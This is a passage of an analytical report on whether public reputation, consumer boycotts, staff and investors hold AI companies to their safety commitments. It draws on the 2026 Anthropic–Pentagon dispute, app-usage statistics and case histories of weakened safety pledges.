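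The graders are independent of the companies, but they aren't neutral. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several prominent reviewers share its concerns. Besides the questionnaire, one other indicator for information sharing rewards agreement with the institute by recording whether a company has endorsed its October 2025 statement. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and strong public support for it.

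The chief executive of Z.ai signed this statement, and no other company's leadership did. Z.ai still got a D for information sharing and an F for existential safety, so the signature doesn't seem to have raised its grades much. Reviewers evidently used their judgement here instead of just counting indicators, which makes the scores harder to game but more dependent on who the reviewers are.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the Index penalises companies with open models. Anyone can download Mistral's models, so business customers can add the safety controls they need and outsiders can examine the models. Mistral also argued that it is dangerous for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. The complaint about open models has some merit, because the Index mostly grades what the developer does, and an open model lets other people do some of the safety work. But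 criminals can also download an open model and remove its safeguards. Nor does Mistral's defence explain its poor results on safety benchmarks or why it hasn't published the framework it promised in Seoul.

Mistral's F for existential safety is more a matter of opinion. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings of extreme AI risk a distraction, so Mistral has no reason to publish a plan for something it doesn't expect to happen. The reviewers think the danger is real and grade accordingly. A reader who agrees with Mensch can ignore that domain and still learn from the other domains.

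Chinese companies can also object to the method, which the 2025 edition conceded was "rather Western-centric" because it rewarded companies for regulating themselves and publishing the results. That is less common in China, where the state already regulates AI. In 2026 the institute gave reviewers a guide to Chinese law alongside the evidence. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud still got an F for risk assessment, and both had published little for the reviewers to assess. When a company publishes little, a low grade is good evidence that outsiders can't tell how it manages dangerous capabilities, but weaker evidence that it manages them badly.

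## How users, staff and investors have reacted to AI companies' conduct

Few people read safety scorecards, but a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon made headlines for days in late February 2026. ChatGPT and Claude users could respond within minutes, and several app-tracking firms recorded what they did. The episode therefore offers rare evidence of whether outsiders act on what they learn about an AI company, which is the third step between a company's conduct and its consequences.

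### The Pentagon dispute

The US military already used Claude on its classified networks when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "any lawful use". In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and Amodei warned that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary but wrote that current models were too unreliable for them.

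The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology within six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also said the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually gives only to firms with ties to foreign adversaries (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*). Hours later, OpenAI announced it had signed its own deal. The contract at stake was worth up to $200 million.

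OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) argued that the deal had stronger safeguards than Anthropic's original contract. OpenAI ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety software and involve security-cleared staff. It also said it had asked the government to offer every AI company the same terms, and had told it not to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

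However, the contract let the military use the models for "all lawful purposes", and barred their use to direct autonomous weapons only where law or policy already required human control. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim about surveillance "misleading at best", and The Intercept (2026) criticized OpenAI for offering no proof. OpenAI had published only extracts from the contract, so users who wanted to punish the less careful company had to rely largely on trust to decide which company that was.

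On March 2, OpenAI announced new wording for the deal that prohibited deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies, the loophole Amodei had described. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had rushed the deal and that this had looked opportunistic. The amendment is the best evidence from this episode that public pressure changed a company's conduct. But outside lawyers and OpenAI's staff also objected, so it is unclear how much the customers contributed.

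### What a 295% rise in uninstalls means

Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published estimates from the analytics company Sensor Tower. The most quoted was that US uninstalls of ChatGPT's app rose 295% on Saturday, February 28, compared with the day before.

The 295% rise means that nearly four times as many people deleted the ChatGPT app as on Friday, but it doesn't show what share of users left. If one user in 1,000 deletes the app on a normal day, a 295% rise would bring this to about four in 1,000. Sensor Tower did not publish the normal rate, so the true share could be higher or lower. People who delete the app can also keep using the website or reinstall the app later.

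Sensor Tower's other estimates for the United States, each compared with the previous day, were:

| | ChatGPT downloads | Claude downloads | ChatGPT daily users | Claude daily users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, February 27 | +14% | +37% | not published | +12% |
| Saturday, February 28 | −13% | +51% | −13% | +5% |
| Sunday, March 1 | −5% | not published | −5% | +8% |

Claude's downloads more than doubled in two days. ChatGPT's rose on Friday and fell over the weekend, and by Sunday they were only about 6% below Thursday's level. ChatGPT's daily users fell by 13% on Saturday, but many people use chatbots for work or study and would have used them less that day anyway. Compared with the previous week, the number was down by only 2%. Lee also reported that visits to ChatGPT's website had fallen by 17% in a week, but the dates suggest that this compares a Sunday with a Monday.

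Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store that Saturday. The ranking reflects new downloads rather than total users, and ChatGPT's mobile audience was still about 60 times as large as Claude's. If 1% of ChatGPT's mobile users had switched to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%. A shift that greatly expanded Anthropic's app business could therefore have little effect on OpenAI's.

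Angry users left ChatGPT more than 5,000 one-star reviews on March 2 alone. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reported that a Reddit post urging people to cancel ChatGPT had received 30,000 upvotes. The boycott campaign QuitGPT gained about 10,000 followers on Instagram. Though large for a protest, these numbers are small compared with ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

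### What a representative survey found

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, worked with the polling company Ipsos to ask representative samples of American adults which AI services they had used in the past week. The results for Claude were:

| Dates in 2026 | Adults surveyed | Used Claude in the past week | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 3–5 | 2,021 | 3.0% | 2.4% to 3.6% |
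| March 13–15 | 2,028 | 4.4% | 3.7% to 5.2% |
| April 3–5 | 1,020 | 4.3% | 3.4% to 5.4% |

An increase of 1.4 percentage points would mean nearly 4 million more adults using Claude, but each estimate is based on 50 to 90 people who said they used it. Epoch AI tested for an upward trend and found one that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.0448). Claude was the only one of the ten services tested that had a significant rise.

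If a researcher tests ten services whose use hasn't changed, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear to have grown at this significance level. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence when there are more tests, and after that correction the trend for Claude is no longer significant. Epoch AI replies that it planned the test for Claude in advance and treats the other nine as separate, which is a reasonable defence. The intervals for the first two waves also don't overlap, so Claude's use probably did grow in early March.

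The survey had no question about why people used a service, so it can't show why use of Claude grew. It also has no measurement from before the dispute. Its first wave began three days after Claude reached the top of the App Store, so it may already include some of the people who switched that weekend. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) has data from the week before the dispute came to a head, when 6% of adults said they used Claude. That figure can't serve as the missing starting point, because Pew asked whether people ever used each chatbot.

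### What lasted

In June, *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) covered the episode using more of Sensor Tower's data. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT only from March 1 to March 5, although the gap afterwards remained much narrower than before. Uninstalls of ChatGPT peaked in the week of March 9, later than the first reports implied, at about three times their usual level. Claude's share of the American audience for AI assistants rose from 4.4% to nearly 14% in the year to May.

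ChatGPT nevertheless continued to grow. It passed a billion monthly users on mobile in May, and an Edison Research survey, covered by PPC Land, found that the share of American adults using it weekly rose from 36% in February to 43% in May. Its share of the global market fell below half for the first time in March, but a company can lose market share while gaining users if its rivals grow faster.

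Daniel McCarthy, a marketing researcher quoted in Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (2026), said OpenAI's active users were "basically flat" immediately after the boycott while Anthropic's rose sharply. McCarthy thinks the publicity drew new people to AI assistants in general, and that they replaced the users OpenAI lost. Sensor Tower's figures offer some support for this. US downloads of Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, rose by 9% that weekend, compared with a daily average of 2%.

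A boycott can cost a company business even if the company doesn't shrink, since it might otherwise have grown faster. OpenAI presumably noticed any business it lost, but lost growth is hard to measure and is a weaker warning to other companies than a visible fall in business.

Subscriptions are better evidence of commitment than downloads because they involve money. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* used emailed receipts to follow Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of December 2025. Six months later, 80.4% of those who had paid only for ChatGPT were still paying for it, compared with 72.5% of those who had also paid for Claude. Among the 2,439 people who had paid for both, the outcomes were:

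- About 67% still paid for both.
- 24.7% paid only for Claude.
- 5.0% paid only for ChatGPT.
- About 3% paid for neither.

People who paid for both ChatGPT and Claude and then dropped one were about five times as likely to keep Claude. But subscribers to both had chosen to pay for Claude before the dispute, and they were only 6% of the ChatGPT subscribers in the sample. If they had kept ChatGPT at the same rate as other subscribers, its overall retention would have been less than half a percentage point higher. YipitData also didn't say when people cancelled, so some may have left in January.

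### Ethics or a better product

Claude was already becoming more popular before Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), by Apptopia, which also estimates app use, found that Claude's share of daily US users among seven leading chatbot apps rose from about 1.5% in January to nearly 4% in February, most of which came before the refusal. Apptopia concluded that Claude's success was "largely a case of product advancement and app install campaigns", but accepted that the rise accelerated as the dispute became public.

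Its best evidence is churn, the share of users who stop using an app. Claude's churn fell from 55% in August 2025 to 36% in February 2026, the largest improvement of any app in the comparison. Protest downloads can push an app up the charts for a weekend, but a quarrel that hadn't yet become public is unlikely to explain why users stayed longer in the autumn.

Discussions on Reddit followed a similar course. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) used a language model to classify posts about AI systems between October 2022 and December 2025. The positive share of posts about Anthropic rose from roughly 20% to 35% over two years, and the negative share fell from 49% to 27%. Posts about OpenAI and Google became more negative. Sentiment towards Anthropic tended to improve when it released a new model, and the paper attributes much of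 the enthusiasm to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Reddit users who discuss AI are not typical customers, but they were the people most likely to hear about a boycott and know how to switch.

Advertising is a further complication. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Claude ranked 42nd in the App Store before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements in February, which mocked OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and that it then entered the top ten. Huang found that Anthropic spent almost 13 times as much on US advertising in the first quarter as it had a year earlier. However, Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, reports that hardly any visits to Claude's website came from people clicking on paid links. Television advertisements could still have had an effect, since a visit from a viewer who types in the address counts as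 unpaid.

The dispute probably caused most of the 50% jump in downloads on one Saturday, because these trends can't easily explain such a sudden rise. The product determined how many of the new users stayed. Rijo reports Similarweb figures that are consistent with this, with the share of new users still using Claude's website after six months rising from 25% to 45%.

People who left ChatGPT in protest had different reasons. Axios found that some cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political group that supports Trump. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) reports that by June, QuitGPT was campaigning against OpenAI's power and ambitions more generally. An AI company that wanted to avoid such a boycott might conclude that it should stay out of party politics, which would not make its models safer.

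### A dispute about uses

The dispute was about what a customer may do with a finished model, and had little to do with whether Anthropic or OpenAI had developed their models safely, had tested them for dangerous capabilities or could keep them under control. Amodei's point about unreliable weapons was partly about safety, but neither company's testing was in question.

Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development, part of how it manages the risk of catastrophe, in the same month. Claude's downloads rose anyway. Many of the new users had probably never heard of the pledge, and others may have thought that surveillance mattered more. Consumers rewarded Anthropic for an easily understood refusal to allow an unpopular use, and they did not visibly punish it for a technical change to a long policy document. This is a reason to expect consumer pressure to influence what companies sell and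 to whom more than how they build it.

The refusal was nonetheless a costly signal in one respect, since Anthropic lost a government contract and risked losing much more. A company that cared only about money might also have refused if it had foreseen how consumers would respond, but nobody could have been confident of that response on February 26.

### Grok after the image scandal

xAI's chatbot Grok provides a contrary case. Around the turn of 2026, people on the social network X used Grok to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The story was on front pages around the world, and unlike a contract with the Pentagon it needed no legal interpretation.

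Grok's users don't seem to have left in large numbers. Apptopia estimated that Grok's share of daily US users rose from 12% in August 2025 to over 15% in February 2026. Users' average daily time in the app rose from under 14 minutes to nearly 22, and churn fell by seven points. Pew found in late February that 8% of American adults used Grok, slightly more than used Claude. In early March, Ipsos (2026) found that 5% had used Grok in the past week and 3% Claude. xAI, which got an F on the Future of Life Institute's scorecard, therefore had at least as many American users as Anthropic, which got the highest grade.

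Apptopia published Grok's figures for only the first and last months, so its share may have peaked in December and then fallen. The scandal may have slowed Grok's growth without stopping it. Since people made many of the images on X, figures for the separate Grok app may miss some of the reaction. International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) reports that Grok's growth had largely stalled by December 2026. That was almost a year after the scandal, and competition from Gemini and Claude explains the stall at least as well as the scandal does.

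The victims were mostly people in photographs, not people who relied on Grok. Polluters also harmed strangers, and their market value fell by little more than their legal penalties. The harm from military surveillance would also fall mainly on people who don't use ChatGPT for anything sensitive, yet many ChatGPT users objected. One possible reason is that any American could imagine being watched. Another is that ChatGPT's users came from across the political spectrum, while people still using an Elon Musk product in 2026 had already tolerated a lot of controversy. Two cases are too few to tell which explanation matters more.

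### Staff

The venture capital firm SignalFire, which tracks careers in technology, reported in 2025 that 80% of the people Anthropic had hired at least two years earlier were still there. The figures were 78% for Google DeepMind and 67% for OpenAI. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way.

Anthropic's apparent advantage in attracting engineers from OpenAI may partly reflect the companies' sizes rather than its reputation for safety. If OpenAI had four times as many engineers as Anthropic, and engineers at both were equally likely to move to the other, four would go to Anthropic for each one who went to OpenAI. Safety reputation also doesn't easily explain the near-tie between Anthropic and DeepMind, since DeepMind has done much less to present itself as the careful company. SignalFire credited Anthropic's intellectual culture and the autonomy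 it gives its staff. Anthropic's employees also owned shares whose value was rising quickly, which gave them a financial reason to stay.

Resignations and signed letters are better evidence of employees' motives than one-star reviews, because the people involved gave up a job or risked annoying their employer. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024, complained publicly that safety had come second to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, resigned in March 2026 over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had already signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits on military use.

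People who leave quietly for better pay don't make the news, so the publicized departures exaggerate how often staff leave on principle. Safety-minded staff also leave Anthropic. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team there, resigned in February 2026 and wrote about how hard it was to let values govern actions. To show that a reputation for safety attracts staff, researchers would need to see which offers candidates accept when the pay is about the same, or whether applications changed after an event such as the Pentagon dispute. Companies have this data but don't publish it.

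### Business customers and investors

Consumer apps are the most visible part of the market, but Anthropic and OpenAI make most of their money from contracts with businesses and from developers who build on their models, as The Next Web's *Claude earns more revenue per user than ChatGPT, Sensor Tower finds* points out. A boycott by consumers alone would not affect most of that revenue.

Businesses also switch less readily. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical decision-makers in 2025 and found that only 11% had changed their AI supplier in the previous year. Those who switched mostly wanted better performance. Developers can switch more easily through OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models. Axios reported that OpenRouter's most used model in February 2026 came from MiniMax, a Chinese company that doesn't sell itself on safety. This suggests that price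 and performance matter more to these developers than safety, although the figures don't show how many had considered a supplier's safety record.

The clearest procurement decision on record went against Anthropic. Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, reported in August that a federal judge had struck down the Pentagon's label. A month later, an appeals court upheld a separate designation made under a different law by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent uses the contract allowed. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and bar its use in defence work. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, according to Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive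 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

This customer saw a supplier that might refuse on principle as unreliable. The same event might lead a bank or hospital to trust Anthropic more with its data, because the company had kept to its limits under pressure, or to worry about depending on a supplier that was fighting the government. When Anthropic warned investors about delayed and cancelled purchases, it was referring to the second reaction, but it didn't say how many customers had reacted that way.

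Most of the venture capitalists surveyed by Papakonstantinou and colleagues said that responsible companies would do better financially. What investors have bought is less informative. They bought Anthropic's shares when it went public in November 2026, and they had earlier bought shares in SpaceX, xAI's parent company, despite the nonprofits' letter about xAI's safety practices. Anthropic's revenue was growing extremely fast and SpaceX also launches rockets, so neither purchase shows how much investors value safety. The purchases do show that a poor safety record doesn't keep a company off the stock market.

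### Low trust and rising use

Most Americans don't trust companies to handle AI well. In a 2024 Pew survey, 59% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use it responsibly. Gallup and Bentley University found in 2025 that 31% trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, up from 21% two years earlier. Both surveys predate the events of 2026, and Gallup's question covered every business that uses AI, not only the companies that develop it.

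In Edison Research's surveys, the share of American adults who had used an AI service in the past week still rose from 52% in February 2026 to 65% in May, a period that included the boycott. PPC Land put the increase at more than 35 million people.

People can distrust a company and still use its product without contradicting themselves. Someone can believe that AI companies are reckless with society's future and still want help with a tax form. Giving up the chatbot would deprive that person of useful help every day and make almost no difference to the risk. Employers and schools also expect some people to use AI, whatever they think of it.

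As in Tirole's model of shared reputations, distrust of the whole industry gives any one company little reason to be careful. But a customer who distrusts every AI company can still vote for stricter laws, which would apply to all of them.

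## Case reports of AI companies' safety promises and publicity

Case reports show how an AI company acts when people are watching, whereas polls and download figures show how outsiders react to it. A well-documented case can prove that something happens, such as an embarrassing article making a company drop a policy, but not how often it happens. Policies that stay secret never become cases, and few people write about companies that quietly keep their word.

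In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) examined 43 disputes in which workers, campaigners or other affected people made specific demands of an identifiable organisation that builds, uses or governs AI. They drew the cases from an incident database, academic papers and news reports, and deliberately chose prominent, well-documented ones, so the success rate in this sample would not be a reliable guide to how the average complaint fares. They found that success was often partial or reversible, and they advise campaigners to keep up the pressure after an organisation has agreed to change.

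### Two companies that gave way

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for some were most of what they owned. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their shares and released most of them from the promise.

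Reputational pressure worked in this case. The clauses became public, people could judge them without technical knowledge, staff and outsiders objected, and OpenAI changed course. It did so quickly enough that the articles must have been the main cause, although it may also have feared lawsuits. The change also required little of OpenAI, which gave up a threat it said it had never carried out and didn't have to delay any product.

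The reform may matter more for safety than its low cost suggests, because the clauses had discouraged former staff from describing what they had seen. Suppose their freedom to talk doubles the chance that outsiders discover a shortcut, from 5% to 10% per period. In the earlier simple model, the most a patient company would spend on safety then rises from 31% to 47% of its reputational earnings.

The scandal may have affected Anthropic too. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic had concealed similar clauses in severance agreements and backed down only after the criticism of OpenAI. The post is hostile to Anthropic and disputes a co-founder's account of how clear the agreements were. But the sequence of events is plausible, because after a scandal at one company, journalists and former employees know what to ask about at others.

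In 2018, Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI under a programme called Project Maven. After the press reported the contract, about 4,000 employees signed a protest letter and around a dozen resigned. Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. It lost revenue and annoyed a very large customer. The pressure came mainly from staff, who had scarce skills and could work elsewhere.

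The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir. Pi and colleagues list a later boycott over Project Nimbus, Google's contract to supply the Israeli government with computing services. Google fired about 50 employees in 2024 after protests against that contract, and in February 2025 it removed the ban on weapons from its principles. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also went from banning military uses to seeking defence partnerships. Maven shows that employees can end a contract, and that a company can wait until they have less power and then reverse its decision. Like Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Maven was more about how a customer would use AI than how safely the company had built it.

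### How safety frameworks spread

If companies compete to be safest, one careful company's policy should lead others to adopt something similar. The best candidate for an example of this is the Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework Anthropic published in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) credits it with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's.

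The frameworks are so similar that the companies must have drawn on common ideas, but those ideas may have spread for reasons other than rivals wanting to match Anthropic's reputation. METR, then called ARC Evals, was already promoting such policies to developers. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit in November 2023. A week before the summit, OpenAI announced a team to prepare for catastrophic risks. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before companies made their promises in Seoul.

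All of these companies were therefore hearing from the same governments and nonprofits, so they could have published similar documents in quick succession even if none of them cared what Anthropic had done. Both explanations are probably partly true, since a government can more easily ask for a policy that one company has already shown to be practical. Internal drafts and emails would show which mattered more.

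The frameworks' most durable effect may be on the law. Anthropic and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* both point out that the frameworks influenced rules for frontier developers in California, New York and the European Union. A careless company can ignore a rival's example or rewrite its own policy more easily than it can escape a legal requirement.

Companies can also copy each other in weakening their safety promises. In April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to relax some safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. Ten months later, Anthropic made its most demanding promises depend on what competitors do. This sequence doesn't prove imitation either, because both companies faced the same competitive pressure.

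### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy had a system of safety levels that "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind, according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this with two lists. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. The second lists measures the whole industry would have to take to keep the risk of catastrophe low, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

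Anthropic gave several reasons for the change:

- If one developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.
- The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but the tests are not enough to show that the risk is high. Slower laboratory studies finish after more powerful models have come out.
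- Governments had done less than it hoped, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- Some of the later safeguards may be impossible for one company. Anthropic cites a RAND report which concluded that developers can't yet protect a model's weights against the most capable states.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

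The argument about competitors is valid but incomplete. In the race models, a lone safe developer loses the prize and prevents nothing, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in September 2023. Keeping the promise has since become harder, because the models are closer to the thresholds and the company has far more business to lose. A promise about a distant event is easy to make, so it's poor evidence of what the company will do when the event arrives.

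Anthropic had also learned more in the meantime, particularly about how hard it is to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. The old policy did lead to some safety work. To meet its requirements, Anthropic built filters that block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons, and it switched on this level of protection in May 2025. Anthropic is the source for why it built the filters, but they exist, and outsiders can test them by trying to defeat them.

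Critics mostly ask whether anyone should believe such promises again. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the change, Mowshowitz reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered every AI company's safety promises worthless. Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, which is a fair defence against the charge of lying. But this also means that the promise bound Anthropic only as long as dropping it would be more embarrassing than keeping it.

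Anthropic could have kept the promise in name by defining the later safety levels so loosely that it would always comply. It considered and rejected this option as contrary to the policy's spirit. Announcing the retreat was better because outsiders could at least see it and react.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with a public list of safety goals, on which it grades its own progress, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review the report in certain circumstances. Unlike the pledge alone, these measures could make unsafe conduct easier to discover. Anthropic then revised the policy three more times by the end of May, so anyone trying to hold the company to its commitments had to follow four versions in about three months.

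When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, Amodei promised to slow down training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and said the company would not bend to business or political pressure, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). His promise sounds like the old pledge, but it sets no threshold and doesn't specify whose confidence counts. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow frontier AI development on its own.

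### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how to control AI much more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. Ten months later the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests.

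It is hard to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the 20% applied to the computing power it had in July 2023 and could be spread over four years. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of the original amount would be only 2.5% of the total after three years. Until it dissolved the team, OpenAI could also have given it very little computing power in the first year and maintained that it was still on schedule.

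The shortfall could have innocent explanations. Computing chips were scarce after ChatGPT's success, and a new research team may not have had enough good experiments to use a fifth of them. But the promise immediately brought OpenAI praise and helped it recruit, whereas OpenAI would have to provide the computing power later, and only it could measure how much it provided. Publishing the team's computing power every quarter would have made the promise much more credible. It might also have protected the team, because refusing its requests would then have damaged the company's reputation.

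### The OpenAI board and an academic report

CSET's 2023 report on costly signals, *Decoding Intentions*, caused a dispute at OpenAI because Helen Toner, one of its authors, was on the company's board. The report treated Anthropic's decision to delay releasing Claude until another company put out a similar product as a costly signal of restraint. It contrasted this with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, which appeared to have led competitors to cut corners.

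The New York Times reported that Altman complained to Toner about the report and told colleagues that criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight, especially while a federal agency was investigating OpenAI. Toner defended the report as academic work. Altman and other senior figures discussed whether Toner should leave the board. Toner later accused Altman of lying to other directors to try to push her out.

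In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and Toner left the board. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety. The dispute over the report was therefore probably one of several causes.

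The episode shows that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cared about the company's reputation for safety, since he would otherwise have had little reason to argue over a few pages in a policy report. But this concern led him to put pressure on the critic, and there is no sign that it slowed releases. The episode also complicates the idea that staff push companies towards caution. The employees who threatened to resign may have been loyal to Altman or worried about the value of their shares, and many may not have thought that safety was at stake.

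### The "not a safe AI company" statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about the danger. It also accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. The first signatories included the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

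Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, notes that the signatories rarely agree on anything about AI. Some want to stop the development of superintelligence, while Guillaume Verdon founded a movement to accelerate AI. A single ideology is therefore unlikely to explain the statement, but the signatories might also disagree completely about what a safe AI company would do.

Several people behind the evidence in earlier sections also signed the statement. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre run the Future of Life Institute, whose scorecard ranked Anthropic first but gave it only a C+. Stephen Casper co-wrote the study of whether chatbots favour their makers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. These connections don't refute the statement, but readers should know about them, as they should know when a company has paid for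 its own audit.

Anthropic did weaken its pledge to pause, but hardly "quietly", since it published a detailed explanation on its website. The charge that its lobbying was self-serving is more debatable. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson's reply that the company had sought "to make safety something on which AI companies compete" and remained true to its vision. This defends Anthropic's strategy but doesn't show that it is working. Anthropic's critics mainly object that building the technology first makes the race worse, which a company could do even if it took every reasonable precaution with each model.

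The next day Anthropic's market value rose 17%, from about $1.5 trillion at the offer price to $1.76 trillion at the close. A gain of that size is ordinary for a first day of trading, so it can't show whether investors ignored the statement or liked it. Banks and the company agree on the offer price, and they usually set it below what they expect the market to pay. Since 1980, American companies' shares have risen by an average of nearly a fifth on their first day, according to data compiled by the finance professor Jay Ritter.

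An event study can't show whether the statement raised or lowered Anthropic's value, because the shares had no trading history from which to estimate how they would have moved without it. If they would have risen by 20%, the statement cost shareholders about $45 billion, but if they would have risen by 15%, it added $30 billion, perhaps through publicity. Investors had also probably taken most of the charges into account already, since Anthropic had changed its pledge nine months earlier and described its plans in the prospectus. By November 28, according to Nolan, the company's market value had slipped closer to $1 trillion. With swings this large, even an effect worth tens of billions of dollars would be undetectable.

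The statement may have been aimed mainly at audiences other than investors, such as engineers deciding where to work and politicians writing laws. Both could respond to it without affecting the share price for months.

### Whether warnings of danger are marketing

Anthropic and OpenAI regularly warn that AI could be catastrophic, and many people suspect that the warnings help them sell it. A warning may imply that a product is extremely powerful, which attracts buyers and investors. It may also help a company obtain regulations that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow. In 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of the latter, calling it "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic promises Trump admin its AI is not woke*).

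Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, argues in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that warnings of human extinction may also distract people from the current use of AI in warfare, where the systems already help to kill people. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 because, according to Fortune (2026), he thought it and OpenAI cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. The ABC News article reports that both companies used his resignation to publicise their own caution.

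The scorecards give companies another reason to issue warnings. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) records whether a company's leaders speak publicly about extreme risks. Anthropic's entries include Amodei's 2023 warning to Congress that AI might help people make biological weapons within two or three years, and four co-founders' signatures on a statement about extinction. Speeches and signatures are not credible signals unless they also expose the company to some loss.

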